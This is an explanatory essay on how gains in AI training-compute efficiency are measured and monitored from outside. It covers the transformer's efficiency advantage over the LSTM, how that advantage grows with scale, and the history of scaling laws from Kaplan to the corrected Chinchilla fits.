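# Transformer dominance and the monitoring of gains in AI compute efficiency

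## What it means to monitor gains in compute efficiency

Compute efficiency in artificial intelligence measures how little computation a developer needs to train a model to a given level of performance. By most estimates, the computation needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls several-fold each year as researchers find better methods and assemble better data. Forecasters often predict the capability of future models from the amount of computing power in use, and some governments have written rules that apply only to models above a certain amount of training computation. Both the forecasts and the rules can go wrong if a jump in efficiency goes unnoticed. Monitoring efficiency gains means detecting them and measuring their size from outside the organisation that made them.

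Almost all leading AI models use the same design, the transformer. Some people think this makes progress easier to forecast, since developers know well how extra computation improves a transformer. Others think it leaves the field open to surprise, since a better design could come from research that few people are following.

### Training compute and the transformer

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement, called its architecture. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the model better at predicting text. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One Nvidia A100, an AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). A training run of 10^24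 FLOP would therefore occupy about 5,300 of these chips for a week, and longer in practice, because chips rarely reach their rated speed.

Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token starts as a list of numbers that passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, giving more weight to the more relevant ones. In "The dog woke up and then it barked", for example, attention can add information from "dog" to the numbers for "it". A small network then transforms each token's list separately. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token. Pretraining loss is the average error of these predictions after the first stage of training, and lower is better.

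*Beyond transformers*, by the investor N47, explains that full attention compares every token with every other, so a text twice as long takes four times as many comparisons. But a transformer can process all the tokens of a text at once during training. The LSTM (long short-term memory), the network that led language modelling before it, processes them one at a time because each step depends on the previous one.

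The same amount of compute produces more capable models each year because researchers adjust the architecture, find better training settings and filter out bad text. They also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. According to a newsletter essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capability of the larger model it learned from for about 3% of the training compute. This overstates the saving, because the usual count leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. The essay also suggests that better data explains much of the overall gain, which would make the common name for it, "algorithmic progress", somewhat misleading.

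### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Suppose an old method needs 10^24 FLOP to reach some level of performance, and a new method gets there with 2 × 10^23. The compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the two, which is 5. Now suppose the developer also spends four times as much compute as before, and uses the new method. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain:

effective compute = 5 × (4 × 10^24) = 2 × 10^25 FLOP

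That is 20 times the original run, so someone who had only the old method would need 2 × 10^25 FLOP to match the result. An observer who counted only chips would have seen a fourfold rise. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) made the general point early that gains from hardware and algorithms multiply, and that a good model of AI progress has to include both.

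The multiplication is valid only if a gain of 5 at one scale is still a gain of 5 at four times the scale. On a plot of capability against compute, a method with such a constant gain shifts the whole line to the left without changing its slope. Some methods make the line steeper instead, so the gain might be 2 in a small run and 50 in a very large one. A single figure for a scale-dependent gain is close to meaningless unless the scale is given with it. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that efficiency trends also need a fixed reference algorithm, since a comparison with an old baseline can overstate progress relative to contemporary models. Heim and Koessler point out that researchers have not agreed on how to measure performance. A complete statement would be something like their example, "4× effective compute relative to GPT-4 test loss".

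Even people who have the data can disagree about what to count. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls these gains compute multipliers and has written that every leading company regularly finds them: many of about 1.2, some of about 2, and occasionally one of about 10. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay that quotes Amodei, raises the possibility of double counting. Suppose a company keeps its chips 60% busy, then buys more, and the larger cluster is only 40% busy because the chips wait on one another. Its engineers then raise utilisation back to 60%. This feels like a gain of 1.5 inside the company, but an outsider sees only more chips at the same utilisation as before, and anyone who multiplies the 1.5 by the growth in chips has counted it twice.

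### Two arguments about one shared design

The case for predictability can be laid out in five steps. Authors are named for the steps they have stated. The other steps are reconstructed from what the conclusion needs.

1. Nearly all leading language models are transformers. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, call it the dominant architecture in the field.
2. For a given architecture and training algorithm, capability depends directly on compute, as Heim and Koessler put it.
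3. Developers have trained so many transformers, at so many sizes, that they know the shape of this relation well.
4. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, data and compute, will go on holding as models grow. N47 describes the improvement so far as largely predictable.
5. So anyone who knows how much compute a developer will use can forecast roughly how capable the model will be.

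According to N47, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could justify spending hundreds of millions of dollars on individual training runs because they could estimate the returns. However, a scaling law predicts loss, which is not the same as capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Even with one design and a perfect scaling curve, then, a forecaster might know how well the next model will predict text but not what it will be able to do.

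The opposing argument starts from the same concentration on one design.

1. The measurements describe transformers and the current way of training them, and they hold only while developers keep to that recipe. Heim and Koessler accept a version of this: if something other than deep learning took over, training compute would become a less useful measure.
2. A much better design may exist. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has bet that one does, and that it will improve on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM; Dubach, in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, quotes the remark.
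3. Attention and money gather on the transformer, so few people work on alternatives and fewer still keep watch over them.
4. A replacement would have no track record, and nobody could read its capability off the existing curves.
5. So the next large gain may come from a direction nobody is tracking, and forecasts and rules based on compute would then fail without warning.

Only outsiders would lack a track record for a new architecture. A company is unlikely to risk an expensive training run on a design it has tried at only one size. The Epoch AI essay cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale, which is why developers test designs as they scale up. By the time a new architecture reached a leading model, its developer would have a scaling law for it.

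Whether a break between compute and risk would come "without warning" is also disputed. Heim and Koessler expect any such break to happen gradually over an extended period. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* predicts a sudden transition to a later kind of AI that needs very little compute to train. There is little direct evidence for either view.

In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker offered a partial explanation for why the field settled on one design, which she called the "hardware lottery". A research idea can win because it suits the chips and software of its day, whatever its merits against the alternatives. The transformer fits this rather well. Graphics processors, the chips behind most AI training, are fast when they can do many multiplications at once, and the transformer lets them do so by handling all tokens together. An LSTM goes token by token and leaves much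 of the chip idle. The transformer's advantage then reinforces itself, because chip makers have reason to tailor new processors to the design everyone uses. As Dubach writes, "What ships is whatever fits the hardware." On this view, an architecture that scored twice as well on benchmarks but ran three times worse would lose.

The hardware lottery complicates both arguments. The transformer's dominance is weak evidence that no better design exists, which helps the pessimists. But a new design could need a fifth of the operations and still take longer to train on existing chips, because a FLOP count doesn't measure how fully the chip is used. Some large reductions in FLOP would therefore never reach a product, or would do so only after somebody had built new hardware, which is slow to make and hard to hide.

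### Predicting, detecting and measuring a gain

Predicting a gain means expecting it before anyone has found it, and nobody does this well for particular discoveries. Pachocki writes that deep learning has a long history of simple insights that people missed for years, and thinks AI systems could set off an avalanche of pretraining advances as soon as 2027. The rate of discovery may be easier to predict. *AI Architecture*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, treats the past record of architecture innovations, which arrive in uneven lumps, as the best guide to the future. It proposes assigning every possible architecture a prior probability and then noting how improbable each new system was. Such a record could show how often surprising designs appear, but not which one will come next.

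Detection is less demanding: it means noticing that performance has improved more than added compute would explain, and it can succeed before anyone knows the cause. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the change in April 2024. The timing roughly matches the rise of reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. But a faster rise in scores does not by itself show an efficiency gain, because developers might have used more compute. Ruling that out requires figures that companies seldom publish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got them for Anthropic in 2026. It could confidently rule out growth in training compute as the reason for the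 company's acceleration, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

To measure a gain, one also has to know how much compute the old and new methods each used, find a level of performance that both reach, and preferably repeat the comparison at several scales. Ho and colleagues caution that even the measured importance of the transformer, the most studied innovation in the field, may depend on how one evaluates it.

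Monitoring is easier when the architecture stays the same. A gain within the transformer shifts a known curve, which observers can re-estimate from a few new models, while a new architecture requires a new curve. But large advances don't always require a new architecture. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the landmarks leading to current language models, and the two after the transformer are reinforcement learning from human feedback (2022) and chain-of-thought reasoning (2024). Both are ways of training or using a transformer, so someone who watched only for new architectures would have missed them.

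### What outsiders can observe

Chips and electricity are the hardest things to hide. Heim and Koessler note that cloud providers can verify how much compute a customer uses without seeing the architecture or the data. But that total doesn't show efficiency, because it looks the same whether the method is good or bad. A company's stock of chips also doesn't show how much compute went into any one model. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models.

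Research papers describe methods directly, but companies choose what to publish, and a result from a small experiment may not hold at full scale. Open weights, the parameter files of a released model, are harder to misrepresent because anyone can inspect the architecture and run their own tests. But only some developers release them, and the files do not include the training data or a record of failed attempts.

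Benchmark scores cover closed models as well, but they stop being informative once models reach the top of the scale, and developers can tune a model to the test. They also arrive late. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, but its unreleased models rule that out. Prices are public and up to date, but they reflect cheaper chips, profit margins and the cost of running the model as well as training efficiency. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the fall in running costs at a given quality to distillation, which can make last year's capability cheap without advancing the frontier.

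The remaining evidence is what companies disclose, and they rarely share data on pretraining loss, as Kaplan (2026) acknowledges in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which publishes Anthropic's. OpenAI had released its own loss curve less than two weeks earlier. Two days after OpenAI's release, METR researchers Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) showed in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Comparing companies is harder, because they test on different texts and split them into tokens differently. Microsoft could compare its results directly with OpenAI's only because it had OpenAI's test set and used the same tokenizer, as Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Pretraining loss also doesn't measure what reinforcement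 learning adds afterwards.

Access inside a company gives the most detailed view of efficiency gains, but the company decides what the public sees. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

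## From LSTM to transformer: the largest measured efficiency gain

Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017, so outsiders didn't have to uncover it, but they have found it hard to work out how much compute it saves. Estimates range from about 7 times to several hundred times. They differ partly because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM seems to grow with the amount of compute, so a test on small models gives a much lower figure than a test on large ones would.

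### How each network processes a sentence

An LSTM processes "The dog woke up and then it barked" from left to right, carrying a fixed-length list of numbers, called its state, from each token to the next. At each token, small learned functions called gates set how much of the old state to erase, how much of the new token to add, and how much of the result to pass on. The LSTM updates its state four times between "dog" and "it", and any of those updates could overwrite what it stored about "dog". In a long text, a fact from the first line has to survive hundreds of updates to a state that stays the same size.

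A transformer computes three lists of numbers for each token, called the query, key and value, instead of keeping a running state. To process "it", the transformer scores every earlier token by comparing that token's key with the query for "it". It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, then adds the values together in those proportions. If "dog" has a weight of 0.7, most of what attention adds to "it" comes from "dog". One attention operation connects the first token to the thousandth as directly as it connects two neighbours.

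The lack of a running state is also what lets a transformer handle a whole text at once during training. As Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, put it, a transformer needs the same number of sequential operations however long the text is, while an LSTM needs 1,000 steps in a row for 1,000 tokens. (When a transformer writes text, it too has to go one token at a time.)

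Nearly all the estimates below count operations, not time, so they leave out this benefit. The transformer's lead was probably larger in days or dollars than in operations.

### What people could see in 2017

In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) trained transformers to translate and scored the results in BLEU, which measures how closely a translation overlaps with human ones. Their model scored 28.4 from English to German, more than 2 points above the best earlier system. It scored 41.8 from English to French, a record for a single model, after 3.5 days of training on eight chips. Sanderson and colleagues put the larger transformer's training compute at 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, which one Nvidia A100 could now do in about 20 hours at its rated speed. Vaswani and colleagues also applied the transformer successfully to parsing, or working out a sentence's grammatical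 structure, an early sign that the design was useful beyond translation.

Specialists noticed the transformer at once, and within weeks Computer Vision News made the paper its research review of the month, in *Understanding Google's Transformer*. *Transformer* (Uszkoreit, 2017), Google's announcement that August, presented the design as particularly well suited to understanding language, when the leading approaches were built around recurrent networks such as the LSTM. By March 2019 a university course had set homework on it. A blogger who learned the details partly for that reason called it "perhaps the most groundbreaking result" of 2017 in deep learning, in *Transformer Networks for State of the Art Natural Language Processing* (2019). Even so, Noam Shazeer, one of the paper's eight authors, has since joked that he would have worried more about the order of the names if he had known how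 famous the paper would become.

People quickly saw that the transformer was important. But the 2017 results came from training runs of roughly 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP, so they couldn't show how large the advantage would be in a run a thousand times larger.

### Seven times or sixty?

Ho and colleagues later estimated the gain statistically, using published results from 103 transformers and 127 other models, most of them recurrent. Even a perfect model could not predict text with certainty, so only part of the pretraining loss is reducible. They estimated that switching to a transformer lowers that part by 4.6%. Because loss falls very slowly as compute rises, an LSTM user would have needed about 7.2 times as much compute to get the same reduction (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 45.7).

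Yet other researchers, including Gundlach and colleagues in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite the same paper for a gain of 60. That figure almost certainly comes from a sentence in which Ho and colleagues report a result from Hernandez and Brown, who found that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 translation model with 61 times less compute. That comparison covers one task and includes three years of other improvements to translation models. Ho and colleagues' own estimate is 7.2.

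However, their formula assumes that loss falls at the same rate with added compute in every architecture, so it could hardly have shown a gain that grows with compute. The gain it gives is almost the same at 10^22 FLOP (6.6) as at 10^25 (7.2). They also didn't control for text length, and they note that tests on texts of more than 1,000 tokens might favour the transformer more.

Sanderson and colleagues derived the 20- to 50-fold range from the training compute of the 2017 translation models. The smaller transformer used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, against 7.7 × 10^19 for the best earlier system, a ratio of 23. The larger transformer used 2.3 × 10^19, against 1.2 × 10^21 for a system of similar quality, a ratio of 52. But that system was an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several separately trained models, so part of the second ratio comes from training several models instead of one.

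### Retraining the old designs

Gundlach and colleagues took a more direct approach and trained the old and new designs themselves. They began with ablations, in which a researcher replaces one component of a model with an older version and measures how much more compute the model then needs. Their test model was a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, very small by current standards.

Most of the changes made since 2017 brought little gain. A newer activation function, which is the formula that the small network in each layer applies to its numbers, improved efficiency by 17%, and a newer way of marking the order of the tokens improved it by 44%. The choice of schedule for the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters, made a difference of less than 5%. Moving the operation that keeps a layer's numbers within a stable range improved efficiency by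 87%. The researchers also found that papers introducing a method generally report bigger gains for it than later papers that include it as one baseline among several, which gives outsiders a good reason to distrust a developer's first figure.

The combined gain was also smaller than the product of the separate gains. When the researchers reversed four of the changes together to make a "retro" transformer, they expected from the separate results that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would perform worse than in the original Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Adding up a developer's list of improvements from separate tests will therefore tend to overstate the total gain.

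The researchers trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes on the same web text. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs about 1.6 to 20.5 million. All the final experiments took three days on eight V100s, an older Nvidia chip. They put the floor of the loss at 1.9 and fitted a curve to each design's best results.

| Point of comparison | Transformer's gain over the LSTM | Basis |
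|---|---|---|
| Loss 3.4 above the floor | 7.9× | Measured |
| Loss 2.5 above the floor | 29× | Measured |
| Compute typical of 2017 | about 77× | Extrapolated |
| 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 352× | Extrapolated |

The modern and retro transformers, by contrast, had almost the same slope, so the small improvements since 2017 multiply compute efficiency by a roughly constant factor, at least at these sizes.

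### Why the gain grows with compute

The fitted curves are power laws. For each design, the loss above the floor equals A × C^(−α), where C is training compute and A and α are constants. A larger α means loss falls faster as compute rises. Gundlach and colleagues found an exponent of 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

To find the gain, set the two losses equal and solve for the LSTM's compute. With T for the transformer and L for the LSTM:

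A_T × C_T^(−0.093) = A_L × C_L^(−0.067)

C_L = K × C_T^(0.093 / 0.067) = K × C_T^1.39

gain = C_L / C_T = K × C_T^0.39

K is a constant that depends on A_T and A_L. Because the transformer's exponent is larger than the LSTM's, the gain rises by a factor of 10^0.39, or about 2.4, each time the transformer's compute rises tenfold. If the two exponents were equal, C_T would drop out of the last line and the gain would be the same at every scale.

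The two measured gains in the table can be used to check the exponents. Lowering the loss from 3.4 to 2.5 above the floor divides the reducible loss by 1.36. That takes the transformer 1.36^(1/0.093), or about 27 times, as much compute, and the LSTM 1.36^(1/0.067), or about 98 times. The gain should therefore grow by a factor of 98/27, or about 3.6, from 7.9 to about 28.5, which is close to the 29 the researchers measured.

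The 352-fold figure means that a transformer could match an LSTM that used 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP with only about 3.7 × 10^19 FLOP. If the gain is instead measured by how much compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer that used 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the same curves give a gain about ten times larger. A statement like "a 350-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP" is therefore incomplete without the name of the model that used the 10^22 FLOP.

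Gundlach and colleagues also combined all the gains from 2012 to 2023 that they could measure or take from other papers, and got a total gain of 3,360-fold at 2023 levels of compute. (Their first version had 6,930, and the abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference, still gives that figure.) Because gains multiply, it makes sense to compare their logarithms. The logarithm of 352, the gain from switching from LSTM to transformer, is 72% of the logarithm of 3,360, so the switch accounts for 72% of the measured progress. The other gains, including the 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data, multiply to about 9.5.

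Ho and colleagues had estimated a factor of 22,000 for the same period, which leaves a factor of about 6.5 unexplained. Some gap seems reasonable. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* described it as puzzling that the first version accounted for so much of the total while leaving out the methods that make long texts practical. Those methods could fill some of the gap, and so could better data.

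### One invention that looks like years of progress

Suppose developers invented nothing after the modern transformer and its mixture-of-experts variant, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Every year they train the same design with more compute. An analyst who compares each year's model with an LSTM finds that the efficiency gain grows by about 63% a year. If the analyst instead compares the same models with dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, the gain stays at a factor of 2.

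Both analysts have measured correctly. Gundlach and colleagues call this reference dependence, and it means that a steady trend in algorithmic progress can come from one old invention plus a growing compute budget. An analyst could therefore report rapid progress for years after researchers had stopped finding anything new.

The zero in the second comparison depends on the mixture-of-experts gain staying at 2, which the researchers provisionally assumed based on other people's results. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later studies in which that gain also grows with compute. The gain is 7 at 10^22 FLOP in one study and 20 at 10^20 FLOP in the other. If either is right, the analyst who used dense transformers would see some growth too.

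Forethought also estimates how much efficiency would have improved if the largest training runs had never grown. Using the first version's figures, it finds that the gain from 2017 to 2025 would have been 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, compared with 21,400-fold with the growth in compute. Efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and almost all of the improvement would still have come from the transformer.

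### What a small test can miss

The transformer's efficiency gain was easy to notice because it was already a factor of 7.9 in a tiny model. A method whose curve was steeper than its predecessor's by the same amount, but which only broke even when the old method used 10^18 FLOP, would show no gain when tested at that scale. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, its gain would be a factor of about 14.

Sanderson and colleagues call an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps little or even does harm at low compute but helps a great deal at high compute. They classify the transformer and mixture of experts as compute-dependent, and observe that the largest advances tend to be in that group. They conclude that hardware limits would slow progress but not stop it, because compute-independent advances would still be available.

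Their experiments are much weaker than the framework. They trained language models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters and added one method at a time. Two supposedly compute-dependent methods, multi-query attention and sparse attention, made the smaller model less efficient, with gains of 0.67 and 0.52. In the larger model the gains rose to 0.93 and 0.96, but a gain below 1 is still a loss of efficiency. The larger model's figures are odd, because both methods ended with a lower loss than the baseline, which by the paper's own definition should give a gain of at least 1.

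The supposedly compute-independent methods helped less as the model grew. Three of them together gave a gain of 3.5 in the smaller model and 1.8 in the larger one. One would not expect this decline from advances that help equally at every scale, though it could be a side effect of stopping every run after 50,000 steps, when full training takes about 600,000.

Critics on a web forum objected that the experiments tested too little. The only compute-dependent method in the first published results was multi-query attention, which is designed to reduce the memory a finished model needs to generate text, but the experiments measured training. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, an essay on the same research, in effect replies that the method's benefits were not apparent in 2019 because memory was not a major concern in small models. But an engineer could have calculated the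 memory savings in a large model without training one.

The critics' better point is that small experiments can uncover important methods. The transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention first appeared in experiments of around 10^19 FLOP or less, about seven orders of magnitude below the largest recent runs. Even a gain that grows with compute can be predictable from small experiments, if someone runs them at several sizes and measures the slope. Gundlach and colleagues saw the transformer's gain rise from 7.9 to 29 using eight old chips for three days. The same test needs little enough compute that an outside monitor could run it on any method whose details are public.

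Larger compute budgets also make such a method easier to notice. Forethought points out that if nobody had invented the transformer until 2026, even a clumsy version would have beaten the LSTM by an enormous margin. So a developer with far more compute than others might be the first to notice a scale-dependent gain, while those with small budgets still have good reason to think it unremarkable.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

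The measured part of the result looks solid. The fits are close, and the transformer's exponent agrees with the values of 0.092 to 0.106 found in an independent study. Gundlach and colleagues also cite work by Droppo and Elibol on speech models, in which the transformer again had the steeper curve. But Bansal and colleagues studied translation models and found little difference in how transformers and transformer-LSTM hybrids improved with more data.

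The extrapolated part of the gain is less certain. On the fitted curve, an LSTM reaches the lower of the two measured losses at a little under 10^18 FLOP. The figure of 352 applies at more than 10,000 times that compute, where even a small error in the slope greatly changes the estimated gain.

The comparison may also have disadvantaged the LSTM. The researchers used a single layer at every size and made it wider as the models grew. They tried two layers, which performed worse at every scale they tested, but that is weak evidence about the best design for a run thousands of times larger. They also left out LSTM variants developed after 2018. However, they trained on sequences of only 128 tokens, which probably favoured the LSTM, since the transformer should do best on long texts.

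Tuning may matter more than any of these. Turning off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, cut the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted curve, that improvement is equivalent to using about 8 times as much compute, which is roughly the transformer's whole measured advantage at the smallest scale. The researchers found and used this setting, but they acknowledge that other helpful settings may exist, because the field spent years learning how to scale transformers and published very little on how to scale LSTMs.

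The total gain depends heavily on the slope, as their own sensitivity test shows. When they made the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, keeping the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, where they had data, the total gain of 3,360 changed to between 485 and 35,860. A cruder version of the test, which also changes the predicted losses inside the measured range, gives 17 to 2.16 million. The switch to the transformer and the 2022 correction account for most of the progress in every version. The 352 could easily be several times too high or too low.

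## Scaling laws: what one shared architecture made predictable

Scaling laws are the best evidence that a shared architecture makes progress predictable, because they let developers forecast a large model's loss from training runs thousands of times smaller. But the first widely used version was wrong about how best to allocate compute, and leading developers followed it for two years.

### One curve for many transformers

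Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. They found that the loss falls as a power of each of three quantities, provided the other two are not holding the model back:

loss ∝ N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters

loss ∝ D^(−0.095), where D is the number of training tokens

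loss ∝ C^(−0.050), where C is training compute, well divided between N and D

Under a power law, each doubling lowers the loss by the same percentage. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95. Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11%. The trends held over more than six orders of magnitude and showed no sign of levelling off at the upper end of that range.

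The transformer's exact shape had little effect on its loss. Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 with the number of parameters fixed, and the loss changed by only a few percent. A wide model with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48. This helps outside forecasters, because companies seldom publish the shape of their models. Small differences in loss still matter, because under the compute law above, lowering the loss by 3% takes about 1.8 times as much compute.

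### Forecasts that came true

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of GPT-4's final loss on a body of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor, L = aC^b + c, where L is loss and C is training compute, to models trained in the same way as GPT-4 but with at most 1/10,000 of the compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results. GPT-4's final loss fell almost exactly on the curve.

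OpenAI also used models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute to predict some of its scores on HumanEval, a set of problems solved by writing short Python programs. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and recorded its predictions before training ended. Most of the predictions were close, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. Other abilities were harder to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, performance had worsened as models got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

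Only OpenAI could have made these forecasts. The report omits GPT-4's size, training compute, data and training method, so outsiders had no curve to extrapolate and could not have placed GPT-4 on one.

Marin, a project that publishes its models and experiments, later made a more open forecast. Before training its largest Delphi model, which has 25 billion parameters and used 10^23 FLOP, it registered a prediction of the final loss. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, the prediction was within 0.2% of the actual loss and took 300 times less compute than the training run.

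### How to divide the compute

Training a transformer takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes C ≈ 6ND operations. With a fixed compute budget, a developer who wants a larger model has to train it on less text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any extra compute should go into model size. For ten times as much compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much data.

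Developers increased model size much more than training data. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Jurassic-1 had 178 billion, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion. All four trained on 270 to 300 billion tokens.

In March 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that these models were too large for their budgets. They had trained more than 400 transformers with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and found that size and data should grow equally. Ten times as much compute should buy a model about 3.2 times larger, trained on about 3.2 times as much text. They summarised the results in a formula:

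loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first number is the lowest possible loss, the second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little text.

These constants were themselves slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and found that the formula didn't fit them. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the last exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made matters worse. The printed formula recommended about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods pointed to about 20. The corrected version also gives about 20:

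loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion by training Chinchilla, a model with a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times its data. The corrected formula gives these predictions for the two models:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
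| Training compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Floor | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Extra loss from limited data | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 2.00 | 1.97 |

Too little training text adds far more to Gopher's loss than too few parameters do. Chinchilla's smaller size raises its loss slightly, but its additional training text lowers the loss by more. The net reduction of 0.026 is 14% of the loss that more parameters and text could have removed from Gopher.

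Chinchilla clearly beat Gopher on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, scoring 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%. Skilled forecasters had expected the best score to reach 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla passed that more than a year early, using no more compute than Gopher. The new proportions may not account for all of the improvement, since DeepMind also changed the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), the tokenizer and the mix of data.

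### What the correction was worth

Under the corrected formula, a model with about 46 billion parameters trained on 910 billion tokens would match Gopher's predicted loss with half of Gopher's compute, a compute-equivalent gain of 2. The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published would give a gain of 3.9.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates the gain at 3.7 for a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. This figure assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule exactly and then switched to Hoffmann's, although the recipe behind many models is unknown. It also seems to rest on the printed constants. Kaplan's rule sets the model size at

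N = 1.3 × 10^9 × (C / 8.64 × 10^19)^0.73

Putting that size into the printed formula gives a gain of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The corrected formula gives 2.4.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* puts the gain at a factor of 1.75 for models on the scale of GPT-2 and 4 for models on the scale of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. It also reports that GPT-3 and PaLM were trained on only 1.7 and 1.4 tokens per parameter. These ratios are close to what Kaplan's rule recommends, which gives some support to the assumption about past practice. A gain of 2 to 4 seems reasonable for the large models of 2022.

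The gain grows with compute because the two rules give similar results at the model sizes Kaplan and colleagues tested, but increasingly different results at larger sizes. Someone who checked Kaplan's rule with equally small models could have found almost nothing to correct.

### Why the rule was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which developers usually lower gradually during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run, so a model that stopped early still had a high learning rate and a worse loss, which would make short runs on little data look worse than they should.

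The explanation was plausible but mostly wrong. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the original result and then corrected one thing at a time. It tracked the exponent a in N ∝ C^a, where 0.5 means that size and data should grow equally. Kaplan and colleagues had found 0.88, which they lowered to 0.73 after correcting for batch size, the amount of text a model processes between parameter updates.

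| Set-up, with each change added to the last | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan's raw result | 0.84 |
| Count the operations in the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Lower the learning rate to suit each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and learning rate for each model size, with a constant schedule | 0.50 |

Leaving out the last layer understated compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest. Small models therefore seemed to have fewer parameters and use less compute than they did, which made the best model size seem to rise too steeply with compute.

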